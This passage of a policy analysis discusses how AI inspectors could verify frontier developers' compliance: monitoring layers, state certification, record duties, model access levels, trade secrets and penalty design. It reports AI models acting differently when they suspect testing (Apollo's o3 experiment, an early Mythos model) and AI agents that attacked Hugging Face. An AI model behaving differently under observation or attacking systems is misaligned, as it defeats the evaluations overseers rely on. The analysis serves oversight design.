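| Network taps | samples of the data that chips exchange | data centre operator and host state | no |
| Sensors | power use, temperature and similar readings | data centre operator and host state | no |
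| Whistleblowers | reports from staff | individual employees | partly, but the state may punish them |
| Interviews | answers from staff | employees, and usually employer and host state | only with staff who travel or have moved abroad |
| National intelligence | spying, intercepted messages and hacking | a government willing to share what it finds | yes |

The three technical layers rely on compute accounting. With sensors, for instance, inspectors would compare the electricity a data centre used with what the declared jobs should have needed. If a developer ran an undeclared job on the same chips, the declared job would run unusually slowly or the chips would draw more power than expected. This method needs better models of how much power each kind of job uses.

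To check that the declared jobs are genuine, inspectors could re-run random parts of them. Suppose a developer had falsified 5% of the segments of a training run and the inspectors repeated 50 segments chosen at random. The chance of hitting at least one false segment would be:

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

A small sample can be very effective if inspectors recognise a false segment when they rerun it. They may not, because chips do not always give exactly the same result twice and a clever developer could prepare false records that pass the test.

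Baker and colleagues also propose a way to protect secrets from theft. The inspectors would supply and guard the computers that analyse the developer's data, while the developer would control everything that leaves the room. The computers could analyse a great deal of information and perhaps report only "pass" or "fail". The chemical weapons inspectors' instruments work on the same principle. In a small trial of the general approach, the British institute worked with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, to run confidential safety tests using security features that already exist in some AI chips.

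Security features built into chips are not yet secure enough to rely on against a government. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high official certification. A flaw built into a chip often cannot be repaired later, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Network taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but nobody has yet built and tested them at the necessary scale, so only the verification layers that depend on people could start soon.

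The greater weakness for a body without legal power is that a host state could block several layers at once, even though they are technically independent. Suppose each layer had a 50% chance of exposing a violation. If all six worked independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 98%. But a host state that turned inspectors away would disable the taps and sensors, along with most of the interviews. If only intelligence remained, the chance would fall to 50%, and an international body would rely on its members for that intelligence, as the International Atomic Energy Agency relied on American satellite pictures of North Korea.

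The design also covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of advanced chips working for several months. The agents that attacked Hugging Face probably used far less, so an inspector might have approved OpenAI's accounts for July 2026 without noticing anything wrong. For such incidents, inspectors need access to the company's logs and staff, which is a reason not to spend a new body's whole budget on monitoring chips.

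### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify states according to how well they regulate AI, instead of inspecting developers directly. Member countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states chips.

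Aviation has a system like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration assessed Mexico's aviation regulator, without having to examine every Mexican aircraft, and found in May 2021 that it did not meet international safety standards. Mexican airlines could not add new services to the United States until the regulator improved. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023.

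Certification needs much less access than Baker and colleagues' design does. Assessors could read a country's laws without permission, and if nobody there had the power to obtain an incident log, they could refuse the certificate without visiting any developers. A government that withheld information about its regulator would fail, because the burden of proof would lie with the state, whereas an inspector looking for a hidden training run has to find the evidence.

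But the Mexican case worked because the United States was the market Mexico needed. An AI organisation would have to refuse certification to the United States, at least under its laws of December 2026, and then persuade other countries to restrict American goods. These restrictions would also be very hard to enforce, because customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used an American model to design a car part. Restricting the models themselves would be easier, though the United States would still be likely to retaliate. Certification seems more useful for stopping developers from moving to countries with weak rules than for changing the rules in the country where most of them already are.

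The September statement included no draft treaty, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had published one in November 2025. Their draft would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size at which California's safety law begins to apply. Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. At $30,000 each, 16 H100s cost $480,000, so inspectors would have to deal with universities and small companies as well as frontier developers. The low limits would make hidden training harder, but they would also greatly increase the number of people who would have to consent to inspection or be compelled by a government.

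### Whether a weak body is better than none

AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group in Berlin, called the September statement a sham solution that would waste time. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he wanted the EU and the United States to enforce existing laws now, including those against computer hacking, and to impose prison sentences on executives or fines in the billions.

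He is right that governments need not wait for a treaty. The AI Office was already sending demands for information while diplomats discussed new institutions. Both efforts can continue, unless governments use the negotiations as an excuse to delay domestic laws.

A weak inspection body could also do harm by making people feel safer than they are. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers are in breach, and a body that sees only what developers volunteer catches 20 of them. It clears the other 80 along with the 900 that comply, so a developer with a clean report still has about an 8% chance of being in breach, only slightly lower than the 10% chance before inspection. A body with strong powers that caught 90 of the 100 would reduce that chance to about 1%. Both bodies would report "no violation found", and most readers would not know that the first body's report was much weaker evidence of compliance.

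Supporters of a gradual approach can reply that inspection bodies often start weak. The IAEA opened in 1957, and its board approved the Additional Protocol, which gave inspectors wider access, only in 1997. But that change took more than time and trust. States acted after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors discovered how much of its nuclear programme Iraq had hidden. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged declarations since 1987 and still have no inspectors. The Hugging Face attack was also a shock, but by December it had led to an appeal and some meetings but no new international powers.

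The better argument for starting with a weak body is that the equipment for a strong one does not exist. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilot programmes with companies and having skilled attackers try to defeat the monitoring devices. Neither requires the power to compel, and developers that say they want an international organisation could offer a data centre for the trials. If governments agreed on a treaty five years later, they could include devices that had already been tested.

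Such a body would mislead people much less if it described its work as research and advice until it could verify anything. When it reported on a developer, it could publish any refusals alongside its findings. Canada's board could do this from its first day without American consent, but it would have to resist calling a model safe just because its developer had been helpful.

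## Which access rights an AI inspector needs

Inspection bodies differ widely in what they may demand and in what a refusal costs.

| Inspection body | Duty to answer | Who enforces it | Who controls physical access | Cost of refusal | What happened after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | no | nobody | developer and US government | bad publicity | ministers lobbied, and testing of new models resumed within weeks |
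| US testing centre | no | nobody | developer | uncertain | unknown, as the centre no longer publishes reports |
| Researchers invited by OpenAI | only as agreed | nobody | developer | a remark in the report | the main model stayed closed to them |
| UN human rights experts | no | nobody | state or company | a published letter with no reply | usually nothing |
| Biological weapons declarations | a promise between states | nobody | state | none | about four in ten members still send nothing |
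| UK data protection regulator | yes, since 2018 for companies | regulator and courts | company, until a judge issues a warrant | up to £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | under its older powers, it searched Cambridge Analytica after 16 days |
| Nuclear inspectors | yes, by treaty | agency's Board and UN Security Council | state | referral, perhaps sanctions | North Korea's two sites and Iran's bombed plants stayed closed |
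| Chemical weapons inspectors | yes, by treaty and national law | member states and their courts | state and plant owner | lost voting rights; fines or prison under US law | Syria stalled talks for nearly two years |
| US audit inspectors in China | yes, for registered firms | the audit board and the SEC | Chinese government | a trading ban on the firms' clients | China opened the files after more than ten years |
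| EU AI Office | yes | European Commission | developer | up to 3% of turnover, or limits on sales | no open refusal known |
| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | yes, for necessary materials | attorney general | developer | up to $1 million for a first violation | no audits yet |

None of these bodies got into a site abroad without the host state's permission or help, regardless of its rights under a treaty or statute. The biggest difference between them is whether refusing access hurt someone who had the power to grant it. Beijing could save Chinese companies from the trading ban by opening the audit files. North Korea and Iran were willing to accept a referral, and a company that ignores a letter from a UN expert loses almost nothing.

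An AI inspector would likewise have the strongest position in the developer's home country, which for most frontier developers is the United States.

### Records that exist and stay intact

An inspector can obtain only records that exist, so the law should first specify which records a developer must keep. It should require a register of every large model, including unreleased ones, and a record of the computing power used in each large training run. It should also require the full results of safety tests, including abandoned tests, the reasons for each decision to release a model, and a log of incidents and near misses.

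The log should include much more than the incidents that California requires developers to report. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that this requirement did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. A narrow duty is reasonable for urgent reports, since officials cannot study every odd thing a model does. But a developer can record near misses in its own log with little effort, and an inspector could learn from them whether the same failure keeps happening.

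Text records are not enough to investigate an incident. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce its behaviour, and search the training data to see how often similar behaviour occurred during training. OpenAI's investigators could not do this with the model behind most of the agents because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. The law should therefore require a developer to preserve the model, its test environment and the relevant training data as soon as it learns of a serious incident. The developer may encrypt the model if it keeps the means to decrypt it.

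A dishonest developer could rewrite its log before handing it over. The law could make this detectable by requiring the developer to send the inspector a hash of the log every night. If someone later changes an entry from March, the log will no longer match the hash the inspector received in March. Staff could still leave out an incident on the day it happens, but they would have to do so before knowing whether anyone would ask about it. A nightly hash of a text file needs no new technology. Brundage and colleagues describe much more elaborate tamper-evident records, covering a company's whole infrastructure, for their highest level of assurance.

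Deadlines should depend on whether the developer ought to have the record already. Five working days should be enough for a log that the law requires the developer to keep up to date, while a question that needs new analysis might reasonably take a month.

The law should also state what happens if the deadline passes. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without good reason, and cite auditing standards as precedents. Those standards are milder, because a financial auditor who cannot get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but does not conclude that the accounts are false.

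For AI, a useful middle course would be to treat a claim as unproven if the developer withholds the evidence. If a developer must test a model for biological weapons risks before release and does not produce the test report in time, the law would treat the test as not done. The developer could not sell the model until it produced the report or repeated the test. A developer that had done the test could resolve this in an afternoon by sending the report.

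### What each kind of model access can test

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access by what an auditor can see. Each is suited to different claims.

| Access | What the inspector can do | A claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | send prompts and read answers | the model refuses certain requests | failures that no prompt has triggered |
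| Some internals ("grey-box") | also see, for example, how likely the model was to choose other words | the model was not close to giving a harmful answer | most of what happens inside the model |
| Full internals ("white-box") | examine and change the weights, and retrain the model | the model lacks a dangerous ability, and does not merely hide it | what the developer knew and when |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | read code, training data and test reports, and question engineers | the developer ran its tests before release and reported all the results | how the model behaves in situations nobody tested |

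Queries can reveal a model's failures but cannot prove that it has none. If a tester sends 10,000 prompts and gets no harmful answers, the tester can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If customers have 100 million similar conversations a day, that still allows up to 30,000 harmful answers daily. This calculation also assumes that the prompts resemble real use and that the model behaves the same way during testing.

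The last assumption has become doubtful. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing passages about the possibility that o3 was being tested raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. In another comparison, inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary customers cannot edit a model's reasoning, so a tester with only their access could not have run this experiment.

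Reading a model's written reasoning is not enough either. In an early version of Mythos, Anthropic found written signs that the model suspected a test in 0.8% of cases, and signs only in its internal activity in 6.5%. Apollo's business is testing models, so it has an interest in wider access, but the figures come from work by or with the developers, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

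Some researchers put more weight on queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls them the minimum for any informative audit and notes that they carry fewer risks than deeper access. It also argues that they accurately show how a system would behave in practice, though this argument has weakened since models began to recognise when they are being tested.

Goyal and colleagues measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data and computing power. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied what each could access. Extra queries and computing power helped more than access to the internals when the task was to estimate whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive when a developer sometimes replaced the model's real answer with its answer to a different input. In an experiment on detecting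 lies by four large language models, access to one internal layer brought most of the benefit, and further access did not always help with unfamiliar kinds of lies.

The first two experiments used small models that the researchers trained themselves, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for frontier models, but the pattern makes sense. An honest developer could sometimes offer more queries instead of access to its model's internals, but an inspector who suspects manipulation should not accept that exchange. The law should therefore let the inspector choose the access that a particular claim needs, rather than set one level for every inspection.

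Inspectors also need the right to retrain models. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a language model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. A developer may truthfully say that its model refuses to help with a weapon, but someone who stole the weights could soon retrain it to help. An inspector who retrains a copy on the developer's computers can find out how much protection the refusals give.

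Apollo Research proposes giving outside evaluators the same kinds of access as the developer's own evaluators, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This is a good rule for a statute because it keeps up with the technology without new legislation. But a developer could avoid giving access to its model's internals by never studying them. A short list of minimum access rights, including the right to retrain the model and to use a version without safeguards, would prevent that.

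### How deep present audits go

Outside testers now get enough time for a basic audit but not for a thorough one. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires signatories to ensure that qualified evaluators have adequate access, information and time. The code sets a minimum of 20 business days, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) found no frontier company that appeared to have given more. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that the longest continuous access OpenAI had given before a release was two to three weeks, although some testers could use versions without safety filters.

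That is roughly the lowest of the four assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues define. An audit at this level lasts a few weeks, costs perhaps $300,000 to $600,000, and can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal. The auditors take most of what the company says on trust, so they cannot detect deliberate concealment.

At the second level, auditors spend months at the company, repeat a sample of its tests and interview staff in several departments. This costs $1 million or more. They can discover that a company published only its best results, but may still miss a secret training run. At the third level, they can examine any system or decision for several years and should detect most concealment. The fourth level adds short-notice visits and several independent teams. The researchers estimate that the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year, which is little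 for a company that earns tens of billions.

Money is therefore not the main obstacle. The top two levels still need technical work, but they also need access that the developer cannot withdraw. An auditor with a contract to examine "any area of concern" has that right only until the developer ends the contract, which it is most likely to do when the auditor finds a problem. A statute could allow the inspection to continue.

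### Models inside the company

An inspector who assesses one model correctly can still misjudge the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for one version of this mistake, in which auditors examine a well-behaved public product while a riskier research model runs elsewhere in the company. A company that develops or uses a powerful model should therefore have to admit inspectors, whether or not it sells the model.

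A developer could enter each large model in the register before training begins and update the entry when staff start using the model for their own work. Inspectors could concentrate on models above a size threshold and on any model that can act on the company's systems without a person approving each step, rather than test every experiment. An entry takes minutes, and four developers have already let METR examine their most capable internal models, which weakens the objection developers may raise that this would slow research.

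Inspectors also need to establish that customers get the model the inspectors tested. A developer can change a product's filters, instructions or tools without changing the underlying model, and a small change may defeat a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues suggest comparing statistical signatures, which are patterns in a model's output that help identify it. The inspector could collect these patterns during the official test and look for them again through ordinary customer accounts opened under other names. The law would have to explicitly allow inspectors to use false names, because a company's terms of use may forbid them.

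### Entry and interviews

Most inspections should not require forced entry, but a company that knows inspectors can force entry is less likely to delay them while it tidies its files. A judge should be able to issue a warrant for a routine visit without evidence of wrongdoing, as under the American chemical weapons act, if the inspector selected the developer by a published method. For an unannounced visit, the inspector should have to show a specific reason, such as a risk that someone will destroy records.

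Once inside, inspectors should run their own searches, which the researchers OpenAI invited could not do. Inspectors should also see the records of who opened, changed or deleted each file, because they may learn more from a deletion the night before the visit than from the surviving documents.

The inspector should choose whom to interview and speak to them without their managers present. An engineer should be free to bring a lawyer, but not one who also represents the company, because the engineer may want to say things the company wants kept secret. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to reveal some violations through inconsistencies, although accomplices may lie well. Inspectors can make lying harder by asking each person separately about details that a cover story is unlikely to include, such as who was on duty when the model escaped, and checking the answers against the logs.

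Compulsory questions raise the problem of self-incrimination, which is serious for individuals but much less so for companies. In the United States, a corporation cannot use the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination to withhold its records. In *Orkem* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must hand over existing documents even if they help to prove an infringement, though officials cannot make it give answers that admit one.

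An AI law could follow the same approach and demand documents in full. It could also require individuals to answer questions but forbid prosecutors to use the answers against them. This would help the inspector learn what happened but could make prosecution harder. In 1990 an American appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a former White House official, because testimony he had given to Congress under such a guarantee might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An inspector should therefore give the guarantee to junior engineers first and consult prosecutors before offering it to executives.

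### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Developers have good reason to control how inspectors read their secret records, but they should never withhold a record because it is secret. Brundage and colleagues point to company mergers, where a "clean team" reads the other side's confidential files and keeps them from colleagues who could exploit them. An AI inspector could similarly read records in a secure room on the developer's premises, with no outside connection. The inspector should be able to take notes, even if the notes have to stay in the room.

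Inspectors often don't need a copy of the model's weights. Casper and colleagues describe a connection through which auditors run their own analyses on the developer's servers without being able to copy the model. Auditors could also build their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Neither method is perfectly safe, because some measurements that look harmless would let someone reconstruct the weights. If a developer objects to a test on these grounds, an independent technical referee should rule within a few days, so that the developer cannot use objections to delay the inspection for months.

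Developers already expose some secrets when they sell access to their models. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use query access to extract training data or to train a cheaper copy of a model. A developer that accepts these risks from millions of customers cannot easily argue that any risk from a few vetted inspectors is too much, although giving inspectors access to a model's internals may still be unsafe.

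Theft is the more serious objection, because stolen weights could give criminals or a hostile government a dangerous model without safeguards. Inspectors can be careless too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 attackers found a badly protected application built by one of its researchers and stole a key to public models. They used about $600,000 worth of computing credits over three weeks before anyone stopped them. In May, a fault in a public website exposed unpublished data, including some outputs from sensitive models that should not have been in that database. An outside security researcher reported the fault, and METR found no sign that attackers had seen the data.

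Neither incident involved weights, and METR has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems. But even an inspector that leaves the weights on the developer's premises may store incident logs that describe unfixed security flaws. It should delete copied logs once a case closes and report its own breaches as promptly as it expects developers to report theirs.

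The risk also has to be compared with the risk developers already face without inspectors. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to carry know-how to a competitor, since developers constantly recruit from each other. A few inspectors in a secure room would add to the risk of theft, but probably not by much, and they might find weaknesses that thieves would otherwise use.

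### Who appoints, pays and protects the inspectors

A public body should choose the inspectors and pay them from a levy on developers. It could employ some directly and hire specialists for particular cases, for example in biology or computer security.

According to Brundage and colleagues, an auditor's independence in other fields comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A specialised audit firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would receive about 17% of its fees from each. A levy would end that dependence, though the public body might put political pressure on the firm.

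A levy would also help address the objection that regulators lack the skill to inspect frontier developers. The worry is fair in the United States, where Sexton wants the testing centre to have at least $100 million a year. A 0.1% levy on one developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million. The British institute has already shown that a government can hire people who find serious faults in the leading models.

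More funding won't immediately increase the number of experts, and many existing experts have worked for developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor who owns no shares in the company. The law should also require the developer to provide technical help, since its engineers can explain in an hour what might take an outsider a week to work out. Until the inspector has enough skilled staff to read everything it could demand, it should use its powers on a few important claims.

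Inspectors and outside researchers also need protection from the companies they examine. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, by Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, discusses how companies' policies and enforcement can be barriers to outside evaluation. A developer could close a researcher's account, threaten to sue over its terms of use, or leave an inconvenient evaluator out of the next round of tests. Retaliation is hardest to prove in the last case, because a company with no duty to invite anyone does not need to give a reason.

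Secrecy agreements are another problem. According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under agreements that gave it no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it had found. A statute should cancel any contract term that stops an evaluator from telling the inspector about a violation. It should also bar a developer from dismissing an appointed auditor without the public body's consent. Researchers who were not appointed could have narrower protection against lawsuits and account closures if they follow published rules on handling dangerous findings, as Brundage and colleagues propose.

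### Whether compulsion would end cooperation

Developers now give some trusted testers more access than most laws would require, under arrangements that took years to build. They might stop if a statute turned every exchange with those testers into possible evidence, because company lawyers would become more cautious knowing that a prosecutor could later read what engineers had said.

But a statute would not remove all of developers' reasons to invite testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments help to validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. A company would still want to find a dangerous fault before its customers did. OpenAI continued to give the British institute new models after the European Commission gained compulsory powers in August 2026, which supports this view. However, this evidence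 covers only one company over a few months, and the powers belong to a different body from the one OpenAI was helping.

Aviation has combined the two approaches for much longer. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator has generally agreed not to use these reports to punish them. This agreement does not cover crimes or accidents, and accident investigators can still compel evidence. An AI law could similarly prevent the inspector from demanding a voluntary tester's notes when the inspector can get the underlying records from the developer. The developer could then speak freely to the tester but could not hide an incident from the inspector by telling the tester about it.

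### Making refusal unprofitable

A company that cares only about money will refuse to hand over a record if the benefit of keeping it secret (B) is greater than the chance of a penalty (p) times the size of the penalty (F):

B > p × F

Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year and expects an embarrassing incident log to cost it $500 million in lawsuits and lost customers. It puts the chance of paying a penalty at 50% because of possible appeals and political pressure.

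| Penalty | Full amount | Expected cost | When refusal stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fine | $1 million | $0.5 million | never |
| 3% of yearly revenue, as in the EU | $1.5 billion | $750 million | at once |
| Fixed daily penalty | $25,000 a day | $12,500 a day | after about 110 years |
| 5% of average daily revenue | $6.8 million a day | $3.4 million a day | after about 5 months |
| Ban from a market that brings $5 billion a year in profit | $13.7 million a day | $6.8 million a day | after about 2½ months |

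The fixed fine of $1 million would be too small to make the developer comply, even if the developer were certain to pay it, but the same fine could ruin a small company. Penalties based on revenue avoid both problems. The EU already allows daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover in competition cases, so an AI law could copy a rule that large companies know.

Even at that rate, the developer in the example could hold out for five months, which is a long time when developers replace models so quickly. The daily rate could start lower, to allow for honest delays, and double every two weeks.

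A market ban also hurts customers, and a government could use one to punish a company it dislikes. Sexton wants any block on a model to be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement. A ban for withholding records should therefore need a judge's approval and end on the day the complete records arrive. It should cover the developer's internal use of the model as well as sales.

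The calculation changes if a court can also make the developer hand over the log. The developer then keeps its $500 million benefit only if it escapes enforcement, so refusal pays only when:

(1 − p) × B > p × F

At a 50% chance of enforcement, a fine of just over $500 million is enough to deter refusal, down from just over $1 billion when the developer could pay the fine and keep its secret. An order that inspectors can enforce by entering the building therefore deters refusal as much as doubling the fine would.

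Everyone can see an open refusal, but a developer might instead send the log with one entry missing. If it thinks it has only a 5% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $9.5 billion, or 19% of its yearly revenue, to deter it. Few legislatures would approve that for a missing entry. If random checks, interviews and whistleblowers raised the developer's estimate to 40%, a fine of just over $750 million would be enough, well within the EU's limit for a company of this size.

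The law can also punish individuals. Since 2002, chief executives of companies listed in the United States have had to certify their financial reports personally, and they can go to prison for up to 20 years for wilfully certifying a false report. Every answer to an AI inspector could come with a similar certificate naming the executive who confirmed that the answer was complete. Before signing, that executive would have a strong reason to ask the engineers whether anything was missing, however large the company is.
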